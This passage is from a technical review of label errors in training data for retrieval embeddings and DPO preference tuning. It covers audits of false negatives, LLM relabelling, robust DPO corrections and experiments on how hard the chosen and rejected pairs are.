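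The evidence on the upper limit is uneven. Only Cai and colleagues and Robinson and colleagues separated the effect of false negatives from that of hardness, and both used images that counted as a match if they shared a class. The evidence from text search is less direct, because a filter that removes the closest passages removes both true and false negatives. An improvement therefore does not prove that the removed passages were answers. Still, the WebFAQ 2.0 results are hard to explain without false negatives, and losses that tolerate unlabelled answers do well with the same kind of negatives that hurt InfoNCE.

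Hard negatives can cause problems even when they are correctly labelled, such as FaceNet's early collapse. Constructed negatives can also teach the model a shortcut. Blair and colleagues stop after 46 training steps because, with longer training on their triplets, the model would start to favour texts whose wording differs from the anchor's.

If false negatives usually limit how hard the negatives can usefully be, the best hardness depends on the dataset's labels, and a cap of 95% or a particular $\beta$ will not carry over from one collection to another. Better labels should also let a model benefit from harder negatives, as they did when Robinson and colleagues supplied true positives.

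## Audits of training labels: false negatives in retrieval and wrong labels in preference data

The only way to find out how many mined negatives actually answer the query is to read them. Researchers have done this for search data since at least 2020. They have also done similar checks on preference pairs, where the errors differ in kind.

### Negatives that nobody judged

The average MS MARCO query has only 1.1 labelled positives among 8.8 million passages. Thakur and colleagues note that the dataset does not record which passages the assessors read and rejected. An unlabelled passage may therefore be one that an assessor rejected or, far more often, one that no assessor saw.

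Karpukhin and colleagues excluded passages that contain the short answer from the negatives, which catches some false negatives for factual questions. The check fails for queries that have no single short answer, such as "name meaning yin and yang".

### RocketQA's hand check

In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) read the top-ranked unlabeled passages for 100 MS MARCO questions. About 70% of these passages answered the question or were highly relevant. For the question "How many kilohertz in a megahertz", the second-ranked passage gave the size of both units and a worked conversion, but it counted as a negative.

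To filter out such passages, they trained a cross-encoder (another name for a reranker) on the same labels. They drew its negatives at random from the search model's top 1,000 results, where answers are rarer than at the very top. They kept a mined passage as a negative only if the cross-encoder scored it below 0.1. The table gives the same MS MARCO rank score as earlier.

| Negatives | Rank score |
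|---|---|
| In-batch | 0.324 |
| In-batch, shared across GPUs | 0.333 |
| The same plus unfiltered hard negatives | 0.260 |
| The same plus filtered hard negatives | 0.364 |

Unfiltered hard negatives were much worse than using no hard negatives, and filtering turned the loss into a gain. But unfiltered mining does not usually cause such a large drop. ANCE improved on the same dataset with passages from the model's own top 200, and *Condenser* (2021) reports clear gains from unfiltered hard negatives, even with an ordinary BERT search model. *Condenser* attributes the difference to the better search model that supplied its negatives.

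### Two-stage relabelling by language models

Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons*, the published version of *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, checked a whole training collection of 15 search datasets. It held 1.6 million queries, each with positives and mined negatives. Dropping eight datasets raised the average NDCG@10 of E5, a small embedding model, from 0.519 to 0.529 on 14 test sets.

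They then audited the 680,000 queries that remained. GPT-4o-mini read each query with its positives and up to 25 of its negatives, and flagged negatives that looked relevant. GPT-4o, a more accurate but more expensive model, then checked the queries that had flagged passages. The first stage cost about $300 and the second about $3,000.

| Dataset | Queries | Flagged by GPT-4o-mini | Confirmed by GPT-4o | Share confirmed |
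|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 485,823 | 391,965 | 326,301 | 67% |
| HotpotQA | 84,516 | 11,268 | 4,756 | 6% |
| Natural Questions | 58,568 | 32,184 | 19,199 | 33% |
| FEVER | 29,096 | 7,764 | 3,577 | 12% |
| SciDocsRR | 12,655 | 2,068 | 351 | 3% |
| FiQA-2018 | 5,500 | 3,632 | 1,833 | 33% |

(They left a seventh dataset, ArguAna, as it was, because its task is to find counterarguments.)

Thakur and colleagues write in both versions of the paper that up to 56% of MS MARCO queries are affected, but the counts in their table give 67%. The 67% figure is probably right, because their statement that MS MARCO accounts for 91.6% of all affected queries matches the counts in the table.

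Neither percentage is the share of negatives that are false. Affected queries had about 2.1 false negatives on average, and most had one or two. If that average holds for MS MARCO, which has 25 negatives per query, about 6% of its mined negatives are false. The 70% in *RocketQA* is much higher because it counts only top-ranked passages.

### Dropping, deleting and relabelling

Once the false negatives were identified, Thakur and colleagues compared dropping the whole query, deleting only the false negatives, and relabeling them as positives. They trained E5 and a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, with InfoNCE and seven hard negatives per query. The table gives average NDCG@10 on two collections of search tests, BEIR (16 datasets) and AIR-Bench (five specialist subjects).

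| Treatment | E5, BEIR | E5, AIR-Bench | Qwen2.5-7B, BEIR | Qwen2.5-7B, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.368 | 0.504 | 0.348 |
| Drop the query | 0.506 | 0.364 | | |
| Delete the false negatives | 0.511 | 0.374 | 0.502 | 0.348 |
| Relabel them as positives | 0.515 | 0.386 | 0.518 | 0.365 |
| Cap negatives at 95% of the positive's score | 0.511 | 0.376 | | |
| Reproduce a reranker's scores | 0.514 | 0.401 | | |

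Dropping every affected query removed more than half of the training data but lowered E5's BEIR score by only 0.2 points. Deleting just the false negatives helped E5 a little and Qwen2.5-7B not at all. Only relabelling them as positives clearly helped both models, so most of the benefit of relabelling seems to come from adding positives rather than from removing false negatives.

The gains are also uneven. About half of E5's improvement on BEIR comes from Robust04, a single dataset of news articles, where the score rose from 0.442 to 0.497. On Climate-FEVER, the score fell from 0.391 to 0.367.

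Three human assessors judged 670 of the query-passage pairs without seeing the models' answers. Thakur and colleagues measured the models' agreement with the assessors using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.39 for GPT-4o, a difference of 7 points, though they write 10. Both models often disagreed with the assessors, so the counts above are rough estimates. The pairs also came only from queries in which the models had found a false negative, so the check does not measure how many affected queries the models missed.

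Some of GPT-4o's mistakes are obvious. The query "Which is a food magazine, Latin Mass Magazine or Saveur?" has one correct answer, but GPT-4o marked passages about two other food magazines as relevant. In another case, the human label was wrong. A query asked when the premier professional ice hockey league was founded, and a labelled positive gave 1997, the year one team was founded. The passage with the correct year, 1917, was among the negatives.

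### Relabelling with open models

In *ARHN*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) also checked the negatives in the same seven datasets, using an open model, Qwen3-32B. For each query, the model first copies a short answer out of every passage or marks the passage as having none. It then ranks these excerpts by how well they answer the query. If a negative's excerpt ranks above the labelled positive's, they relabel the negative as a positive. They delete negatives that contain an answer but rank below the positive, and keep those without an answer as negatives.

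The deletion rule applies when either label is doubtful. For the query "what are normal numbers for glaucoma", the labelled passage gives a normal eye pressure of 12 to 21, while two mined negatives give 10 to 21. Training the model to push those two away would teach it little about relevance.

Deletion and relabelling together raised E5's BEIR average from 0.508 to 0.521, above the 0.515 that Thakur and colleagues reached with GPT-4o. Deletion alone gave 0.510. Choi and colleagues report 0.511 for relabelling alone and conclude that the two steps reinforce each other. But all 16 scores behind that 0.511 match, to three decimal places, the scores Thakur and colleagues got by deleting the negatives that GPT-4o-mini had flagged. Different training data is unlikely to produce identical scores, so the relabelling column was probably copied by mistake.

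Results for a larger embedding model don't have this problem. Its average was 0.546 without changes, 0.547 with deletion, 0.551 with relabelling and 0.554 with both. Relabelling again contributed more than deletion.

A weak labelling model can make the training data worse. When Qwen3-8B replaced Qwen3-32B, E5's average fell to 0.501, below its score on the original data. The smaller model turned 3.1 of every ten negatives into positives and deleted another 3.9, compared with 1.6 and 2.2 for the larger one. That left only three hard negatives per query on average, so the loss of good negatives may have contributed to the drop along with the bad positives. Agreement with human judges, measured by kappa, is a poor guide to whether relabelling will help. It was 0.31 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger, but GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.32 in the earlier check, and relabelling with it alone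 had raised E5's average to 0.514.

### How reliable preference labels are

In preference datasets, a judge has usually seen every response, so the doubt is about how good the judgement was. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt. The version for DPO uses the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picks the rejected one at random from the other three, as *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes.

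*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an audit of DPO datasets, gives several reasons to doubt UltraFeedback. GPT-4 often gave the chosen and rejected responses the same score. Human agreement was only 59% to 68%, and a reward model that UltraFeedback's makers trained on the data was right 66% to 71% of the time. The audit's own reward model agreed with about 75% of the labels.

An agreement rate of 65% does not mean that 35% of the labels are wrong. Suppose two judges must each name a winner, and each independently prefers the better response with probability $p$. They agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so agreement of 59% to 68% corresponds to $p$ between 71% and 80%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, honest judges would disagree this often about responses whose rewards differ by 0.9 to 1.4.

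The disagreements seem to concentrate on close pairs, although the evidence is indirect. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) predicts preferences with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. On UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF (a set of human comparisons from Anthropic), the probe's errors clustered on pairs of similar length. The paper attributes this to preferences being most subjective for such pairs. Another possibility is that the probe relies partly on length, which is less informative when the lengths are similar.

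*When Data is the Algorithm* also tested removing the pairs that its reward model ranked in the opposite order to their labels. This improved almost all benchmark results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B trained with DPO on several datasets. The improvement shows that the filter is useful but not that the removed labels were wrong, because a reward model also misranks some correctly labeled pairs, especially close ones.

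### Correcting for a known rate of flips

Another approach is to leave the labels alone and change the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that someone has swapped the two responses in each pair with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of what they contain. Write $L(y_w, y_l)$ for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and $L(y_l, y_w)$ for the loss on the swapped pair. Their corrected loss is

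$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,L(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

For a pair whose true winner leads by a margin of 1, with a flip rate of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the ordinary loss is 0.31 with the right label and 1.31 with the wrong one, so its average over flips is 0.41. The corrected loss is 0.19 with the right label and 1.44 with the wrong one. Its average is $0.9 \times 0.19 + 0.1 \times 1.44 = 0.31$, which equals the ordinary loss on clean data.

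Chuang and colleagues' correction for contrastive losses likewise subtracts the unwanted part of a mixture and rescales the rest.

Both corrections require a rate that nobody knows exactly (the share of flipped pairs for DPO, the share of matches in the pool for contrastive learning), and neither identifies which labels are wrong. The DPO correction is easier to apply because swapping the chosen and rejected responses gives the wrong version of a pair, whereas the contrastive correction needs samples of true matches.

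The corrected loss gives every pair more weight because it has no information about which pairs are mislabeled. Chowdhury and colleagues show that each pair's weight is the ordinary DPO weight plus $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Conservative DPO, an older method, averages the two losses as $(1-\varepsilon)L(y_w,y_l) + \varepsilon L(y_l,y_w)$, which instead subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the ordinary weight.

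| Margin | DPO weight | Conservative, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Robust, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.09 | 0.13 |

The conservative loss stops widening a pair's margin at about 2.2 and narrows it beyond that point, whereas the robust loss keeps widening it without limit. The robust loss also pushes a flipped pair further in the wrong direction than DPO does, so the more numerous correct pairs must outweigh this error. For a single pair the robust loss has no lower limit, so a model flexible enough to memorise every label could keep lowering it indefinitely. Chuang and colleagues' floor prevents a similar breakdown, but robust DPO has no such floor, and its proofs instead assume that the model's parameters stay within bounds.

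Label noise also makes data less informative. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO on clean data, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels flipped. That factor is 1.6 at 10%, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

### Experiments that flip labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier providing the true reward. They flipped the labels on 40% of the 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO, the same as DPO trained on clean labels.

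This test suits the method well because the experimenters knew the flip rate and gave every pair the same chance of a flip. They had also discarded pairs whose rewards differed by less than 0.1, where real errors would be most common. On HH-RLHF, where the flip rate is unknown, they tried four values for it and chose 0.1. Robust DPO raised the win rate of Llama-2-7B over its starting point by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

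*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also finds that DPO is vulnerable to swapped pairs, though less so to noise in individual responses. To address this, the paper adds a second parameter that changes how much each pair counts.

*PLC-DPO* (2026), which tries to infer the correct labels during training, compares methods on copies of UltraFeedback with the labels swapped in 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the pairs. Published noise rates of this kind measure only the noise the experimenters added. The 0% copy still contains the original mistakes, and if a quarter of the original labels were wrong, swapping 30% at random would leave 40% wrong.

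### Expected reversals and false negatives

A reversed preference label is a different kind of error from a false negative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the lower reward wins 38% of comparisons when the rewards differ by 0.5 and 5% when they differ by 3. The model is supposed to fit these reversals. If judges make 100 comparisons of a pair whose rewards differ by 0.5, the estimated gap will be about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.2. After 1,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.07. The estimate depends on how often reversals occur, and without any it would be infinite.

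A false negative does not average out in this way. If a passage answers the query but nobody labelled it relevant, it counts as a negative every time the miner finds it. More training on the same labels only strengthens the model's prediction that the passage is irrelevant.

Chowdhury and colleagues preserve this distinction by modeling label flips in addition to the Bradley-Terry reversals. Users of the method can easily confuse the two by setting $\varepsilon$ to the observed rate of disagreement, which exaggerates the preference. Suppose A beats B 62% of the time because their rewards differ by 0.5, and no label is flipped. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the correction yields a win rate of $(0.62-0.2)/0.6$, or 70%, and a reward gap of 0.87. With $\varepsilon = 0.38$, the observed rate of disagreement, it yields a win rate of 100% and an infinite gap.

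Reversals average out only if there are many comparisons, the choice of which responses to compare does not depend on which one wins, and judges do not consistently favor some irrelevant feature. If GPT-4 overrates long answers, for example, another thousand labels from it will have the same bias. A typical pair is compared only once, so the averaging has to happen across similar pairs, through the parameters they share.

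UltraFeedback's selection rule violates the first condition. If four responses are equally good and GPT-4's scores differ by chance, the rule still produces an ordinary preference pair, with nothing to show that another round of scoring might have reversed the order.

Constructed preference pairs are the closest parallel to false negatives in retrieval. *PLC-DPO* describes HH-Golden as a dataset that keeps prompts from HH-RLHF and replaces the preferred responses with better ones from another source. Each rejected response originally lost to a different answer, so its label now depends on the assumption that the replacement is better, just as a mined negative depends on the assumption that an unlabelled passage is irrelevant. If the replacements are not better for a particular type of prompt, more data built the same way will repeat the mistake.

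### Swapping, deleting and declaring ties

In retrieval, relabelling false negatives helped more than deleting them because it gave queries additional positives, and a query can have any number of those. A DPO pair has only one preferred response, so if an audit finds that the rejected response is good, one can swap the two responses, delete the pair or label it a tie.

Swapping every label that a new judge disputes makes the labels only as accurate as that judge. Suppose the original labels are right 75% of the time, a reward model is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Swapping every pair on which they disagree replaces the old labels with the reward model's, so accuracy falls to 70%. Deleting those pairs keeps 60% of the data, of which 87.5% is correct. In practice, both will be less accurate on the same close pairs, so the gain from deletion will be smaller. Chowdhury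 and colleagues leave open how robust DPO compares with swapping suspect labels, and Gao and colleagues have tested label flipping on the pairs they call difficult.

Deleting pairs also changes what the model learns from correctly labelled ones. If a second judge follows the same Bradley-Terry probabilities and only the pairs on which both judges agree are kept, the odds in the remaining data are the square of the true odds, so 62 to 38 becomes 73 to 27. The learned reward gap doubles, which has the same effect on the optimal model as halving $\beta$. An improvement from filtering, such as the one in *When Data is the Algorithm*, is therefore more convincing if the comparison includes DPO on the full data with a lower $\beta$.

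A tie can be written as a loss that gives each order half the weight:

$$L_{\text{tie}} = \tfrac{1}{2}L(y_w, y_l) + \tfrac{1}{2}L(y_l, y_w)$$

Labeling a pair as a tie is equivalent to conservative DPO with $\varepsilon = 1/2$, where the loss is lowest at a margin of zero. Every margin is zero when training starts, so a tied pair produces no gradient at first. If the margin later moves away from zero, the pair's gradient pushes it back. Like deleting a false negative, labeling a pair as a tie removes the gradient from a wrong label, but it doesn't give the model a new example to move toward.

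In preference data, the closest counterpart to relabelling a passage as a positive is forming a new pair. UltraFeedback has four scored responses per prompt, so a good response that narrowly lost to another could become the chosen response against a clearly worse one. The model would then learn from a second good response, and the doubtful comparison between the two good responses could be dropped or labelled a tie.

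## Experiments that vary the difficulty of DPO pairs

Besides correcting labels, developers can choose which pairs to train on, but experiments on that choice seem to contradict each other. Some researchers discard hard pairs, others search for them, and one group found that the choice of rejected response made little difference. The results disagree partly because researchers use "hard" to mean different things, and partly because some experiments changed the chosen response along with the rejected one.

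Most of these experiments use AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts. A judge, usually a language model, compares the trained model's answer to each prompt with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins. Judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also has a length-controlled win rate that adjusts for this.

### Pairs with a high held-out loss

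Gao and colleagues call a pair hard if it has a high loss under DPO models that did not train on it. They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on the smaller Argilla set. Each training run used all the pairs in random order, all the pairs sorted from easy to hard, or only the easiest pairs in random order (50% of UltraFeedback, 60% of the Argilla set). The starting model, loss and learning rate stayed the same, but the chosen responses changed with the pairs. The reward model ArmoRM was the judge.

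Across the four models, including the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% on UltraFeedback and by less on the Argilla set. Sorted and shuffled easy pairs gave similar results, so most of the benefit came from leaving out hard pairs rather than from the order. Learning rate tuning doesn't explain the difference, since Gao and colleagues had picked the rate that worked best for the full data in random order.

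Leaving out the hard pairs also lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems. All four models did worse after training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback than after ordinary DPO. Llama-3-8B fell from 54.8% to 48.8% and Mistral-7B from 30.4% to 14.5%. Part of Mistral's drop came from correct answers in the wrong format, but adding the next 10% of pairs raised its score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues note that maths examples are often among the hard ones, so a general chat benchmark can fail to show how leaving out hard pairs weakens a model.

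### Wrong labels among the hard pairs

Gao and colleagues concluded that label noise is not the main reason hard pairs hurt performance. They swapped the labels on the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs and trained Mistral-7B on the result, but performance still dropped.

Swapping all of those labels helps only if more than half are wrong to begin with, so the test doesn't rule out a smaller share of errors. If a third were wrong, for example, swapping them all would leave two thirds wrong. Swapping only the labels that conflicted with ArmoRM's rankings raised the length-controlled win rate on UltraFeedback slightly, from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3-8B. These small gains are better evidence against label noise, although ArmoRM's rankings are sometimes wrong too.

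High-loss pairs can also be expected to include reversed labels. If a model's implicit rewards equal the true rewards and two responses differ in reward by 3, the loss is 0.05 when the judge preferred the better response and 3.05 when it preferred the worse one. For a difference of 0.5, the losses are 0.47 and 0.97. When difficulty is measured by loss, the hardest pairs are therefore reversals between responses of very different quality, rather than pairs of similar quality.

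Removing high-loss pairs thus filters comparisons partly by which response won, so some of the benefit may come from an effect like that of lowering $\beta$. The same is true of deleting the pairs that a second judge disputes.

### A rerun with another judge

Gao and colleagues built Selective DPO on these findings. It trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, from easy to hard. Pang and colleagues reran it in 2026 with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

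| Experiment | Length-controlled win rate, DPO → Selective DPO | Raw win rate, DPO → Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gao: Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 15.1 → 27.1 | 12.5 → 28.9 |
| Gao: Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 18.2 → 24.9 | 15.5 → 25.3 |
| Pang: Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 5.1 → 3.9 | 4.7 → 5.5 |
| Pang: Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 9.4 → 8.9 | 16.8 → 30.4 |
| Pang: Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 2.4 → 3.1 | 3.6 → 5.6 |
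| Pang: Llama-3-8B, Argilla | 2.9 → 3.6 | 12.2 → 5.2 |
| Pang: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its own responses | 19.5 → 3.3 | 20.3 → 1.1 |

This is a partial replication at best. The raw win rate rose in three of the five reruns and the length-controlled rate in two. On UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B gained almost 14 points before the correction for length and lost half a point after it, so longer answers probably explain that gain. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends toward long answers. The instruction-tuned model's collapse in the last row is harder to interpret, because a badly tuned run could also have caused it.

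The choice of judge can change which model scores higher. For Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, Gao and colleagues took their DPO scores from the paper on SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, and Pang and colleagues scored the models that the same paper had released. On Llama-3-8B, SimPO beat DPO by 22.0% to 18.2% under the older judge, but DPO beat SimPO by 9.4% to 6.8% under GPT-4.1. The order also reversed for Mistral-7B. Differences of a few points between datasets should therefore be checked with more than one judge.

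### Small quality gaps

Pang and colleagues measured difficulty by the rating gap. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the size of the gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with ordinary DPO. Win rates were highest for the largest gaps and lowest for the smallest.

These experiments did not hold the quality of the chosen responses fixed. Two poor responses can form a small-gap pair, but a wide-gap pair requires a chosen response well above the bottom of the scale. The chosen responses were therefore probably better in the wide-gap sample.

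Pan and colleagues separated the two effects. They built several datasets from UltraFeedback, scored the responses with a reward model and trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each. In the table, scores closer to zero are better.

| Average score of chosen responses | Average gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
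| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

With identical chosen responses, a wider gap added only 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. Better chosen responses added 8.7 points when the gap stayed near 3.5. A wide gap alone doesn't explain the 4.6-point difference between the first and fourth rows, because the third row has an even wider gap than the first and scores only 0.8 points above the fourth. Much of the advantage that Pang and colleagues found for wide-gap pairs could therefore come from better chosen responses.

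### Varying only the rejected response

Pan and colleagues also varied one side of the pair at a time. For each prompt, they ranked five responses by their scores from an external reward model. They then either kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected response, or kept the worst as the rejected one and varied the chosen response. A hard rejected response here is one with a high score, which means a small quality gap when the chosen response is fixed.

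| What varied | Dataset | Worst | Low | Medium | High | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected response | Open Assistant 2 | 20.9 | 19.2 | 19.3 | 19.6 | |
| Rejected response | UltraFeedback | 36.5 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 33.6 | |
| Chosen response | Open Assistant 2 | | 15.2 | 17.0 | 17.4 | 20.9 |
| Chosen response | UltraFeedback | | 25.8 | 26.7 | 30.9 | 36.5 |

The numbers are length-controlled win rates, and the untrained model scored 12.7. Changing the chosen response moved the win rate by 5.7 points on Open Assistant 2 and 10.7 on UltraFeedback, while changing the rejected response moved it by 1.7 and 2.9. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rejected response is not a reliable guide to performance. That is slightly too strong for UltraFeedback, where easy pairs had a small advantage. The win rate fell with each improvement in the rejected response, as did scores on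 MMLU (general knowledge) and IFEval (instruction following).

A further experiment helps explain why the effect is small. Pan and colleagues trained the model to imitate the best responses, without any rejected ones, and got 18.7% on Open Assistant 2 and 35.8% on UltraFeedback. The best DPO runs reached 20.9% and 36.5%. Nearly all of the improvement in that setting comes from imitating good answers that the model had not written itself, and the rejected responses add little.

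The source of the responses mattered more than their rating. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% of data whose rejected responses came from the model being trained, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. When the chosen responses were poor, the same change raised the win rate by only 1.9 points.

### Small-gap pairs under supervised fine-tuning

Pang and colleagues also use small-gap pairs for imitation. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the UltraFeedback pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, starting with the widest gaps. It then uses supervised fine-tuning to train the model to reproduce the chosen responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs, ignoring the rejected ones. On Llama-3-8B, MixDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.4%, against 9.4% for ordinary DPO. Stopping after the DPO stage gave a lower length-controlled rate than the full method, so the small-gap pairs were still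 useful.

But MixDPO did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard, a set of more demanding prompts, by 16.6% to 20.4%. Its results also don't support using hard rejected responses, since the method never uses them. MixDPO shows that the chosen responses in small-gap pairs are worth imitating, as one would expect if both responses in such pairs are often good. One would have to fine-tune on the same number of chosen responses from wide-gap pairs to test whether the small gap matters.

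Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowered the win rate to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5 lowered the win rate to 3.8%, about where the model had started. At 1.5, half the dataset had moved from DPO to imitation. Pairs with gaps between 0.5 and 1.5 seem to help more as comparisons than as examples to imitate, although moving them also left less data for DPO.

### The best place to take the rejected response

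When the model writes its own training responses, the size of the gap has a much larger effect. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 responses per prompt from each of four models and scored them with ArmoRM. For each prompt, they computed the mean score $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. These give 21 possible pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each model, 84 in all.

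The best results usually came from a chosen response at $\mu + 2\sigma$ and a rejected one at $\mu - 2\sigma$. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pair gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than the usual pairing of the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Moving the rejected response up to $\mu + \sigma$, with the chosen response unchanged, cut the win rate to 34.6%. None of the 84 models performed worse than its starting point.

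The difference of 13.6 points is far larger than the 2.9 that Pan and colleagues found on UltraFeedback. One likely reason is that the model itself generated the chosen responses here. It can already write them, so it learns less from imitating them and has to learn more from the contrast with the rejected responses. Another is that a reward model can easily misrank two of the best samples for a prompt, which would swap the chosen and rejected responses in a pair at $\mu + 2\sigma$ and $\mu + \sigma$.

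Xiao and colleagues use a different middle range from FaceNet's semi-hard rule, which left out the hardest negatives. They leave out both the easiest rejected responses and those nearly as good as the chosen one. Pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting. The model also rarely produces responses like the lowest-scoring of 200 samples, so learning to avoid them may change little in its usual answers.

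The exact position may not matter much. For practical use, they recommend rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random samples as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average only $1.2\sigma$ below the mean, so this recipe is closer to $\mu - \sigma$. The lowest of 200 is on average about $2.7\sigma$ below the mean.

When the chosen response was the best of 400 samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1% with a less extreme rejected response, against 42.0% with the lowest-scoring of the 400. DPO with only five samples per prompt had already reached 48.2% in earlier work by others, so most of the advantage comes from avoiding the damage that extreme rejected responses do, and little from the extra samples.

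### Rejected responses with a high implicit reward

The strongest case for hard rejected responses comes from Chen and colleagues, who measure difficulty by the implicit reward under the current model. Their main dataset, Nectar, has seven ranked responses per prompt from different language models. They kept the top response as the chosen one and dropped the second to avoid pairs with doubtful labels. For ordinary DPO, they picked the rejected response at random from the other five. For their method, MC-PO, they sampled it from the same five with a probability that rises with implicit reward.

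The table gives raw win rates as judged by Mistral-Large. In the last row, the model being trained wrote all the candidates.

| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2, random → MC-PO | Arena-Hard, random → MC-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Nectar | 25.1 → 30.9 | 42.0 → 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Nectar | 33.7 → 35.8 | 60.3 → 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its own responses | 64.2 → 66.9 | 75.9 → 76.7 |

MC-PO outperformed the alternatives in every comparison. Its largest gains, on Mistral-7B, are the least certain because the results of ordinary DPO on that model varied widely across three runs, with standard deviations of 6.8 and 11.9 points. Chen and colleagues report that the method helps less when one model writes all the candidates, because those candidates are less varied. The results for the two Llama models fit this pattern on Arena-Hard, where the gain over DPO shrank from 3.5 points to 0.8,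 but not on AlpacaEval 2.

They also tried always taking the candidate with the highest implicit reward, or always the one with the lowest. Taking the highest did about as well as sampling when there were five good candidates. Taking the lowest, which is the closest DPO equivalent of training on easy negatives, did worst and gave the most variable results. This agrees with the DPO loss, which gives a pair little weight when training has already made the rejected response less likely.

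Choosing pairs carefully worked better than adding more of them. Pairing the chosen response with every candidate and running ordinary DPO on the larger set made training take four times as long, and the Llama model scored 34.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 59.6% on Arena-Hard. MC-PO scored higher on both benchmarks and added only about 30% to the training time.

### Near misses in mathematics

Lu and colleagues use near misses, such as the notebook solution that fails in its last line, which are hard because they resemble correct solutions. They started with about 600,000 solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter model, mostly to competition-style problems. They used an automatic checker to discard hopeless attempts and kept about 10,000 pairs. They then trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models on these pairs and, for comparison, on random pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution, with the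 same learning rate and number of training steps.

| Starting model | GSM8K: before, random pairs, near misses | MATH: before, random pairs, near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 71.9, 72.6, 74.2 | 55.3, 54.5, 57.2 |
| The same, fine-tuned on maths solutions | 76.3, 77.1, 80.1 | 65.2, 64.1, 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math Instruct | 83.4, 84.0, 86.2 | 76.2, 75.3, 77.7 |

Training on near misses gave higher accuracy than training on random pairs in all six comparisons, and random pairs lowered accuracy on MATH, the harder test. These scores are more trustworthy than win rates because a program checks each answer against the known solution, so answer length and a judge's preferences can't affect them.

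The cause of the gain is less clear, because three things changed together. The checker selected the rejected solutions, it favoured chosen solutions with sound reasoning, and the new pairs got unequal weights in the loss. Chosen solutions in the random pairs needed only a correct final answer, so some may have reached it by faulty steps. Lu and colleagues blame such noise for the losses on MATH. The weights don't clearly favour one kind of difficulty either, because the rule selects wrong solutions in which the model has high confidence, but the weight rises as confidence falls. A cleaner test would use near misses with equal weights and the same chosen solutions as the random pairs.

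### More than one rejected response

Chen and colleagues also tried up to three rejected responses per prompt on Nectar with Llama-3.1-8B, using the softmax form of the loss.

| Rejected responses per prompt | AlpacaEval 2: random, MC-PO | Arena-Hard: random, MC-PO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7, 35.8 | 60.3, 63.8 |
| 2 | 33.7, 36.7 | 61.5, 64.5 |
| 3 | 34.4, 37.4 | 61.2, 66.2 |

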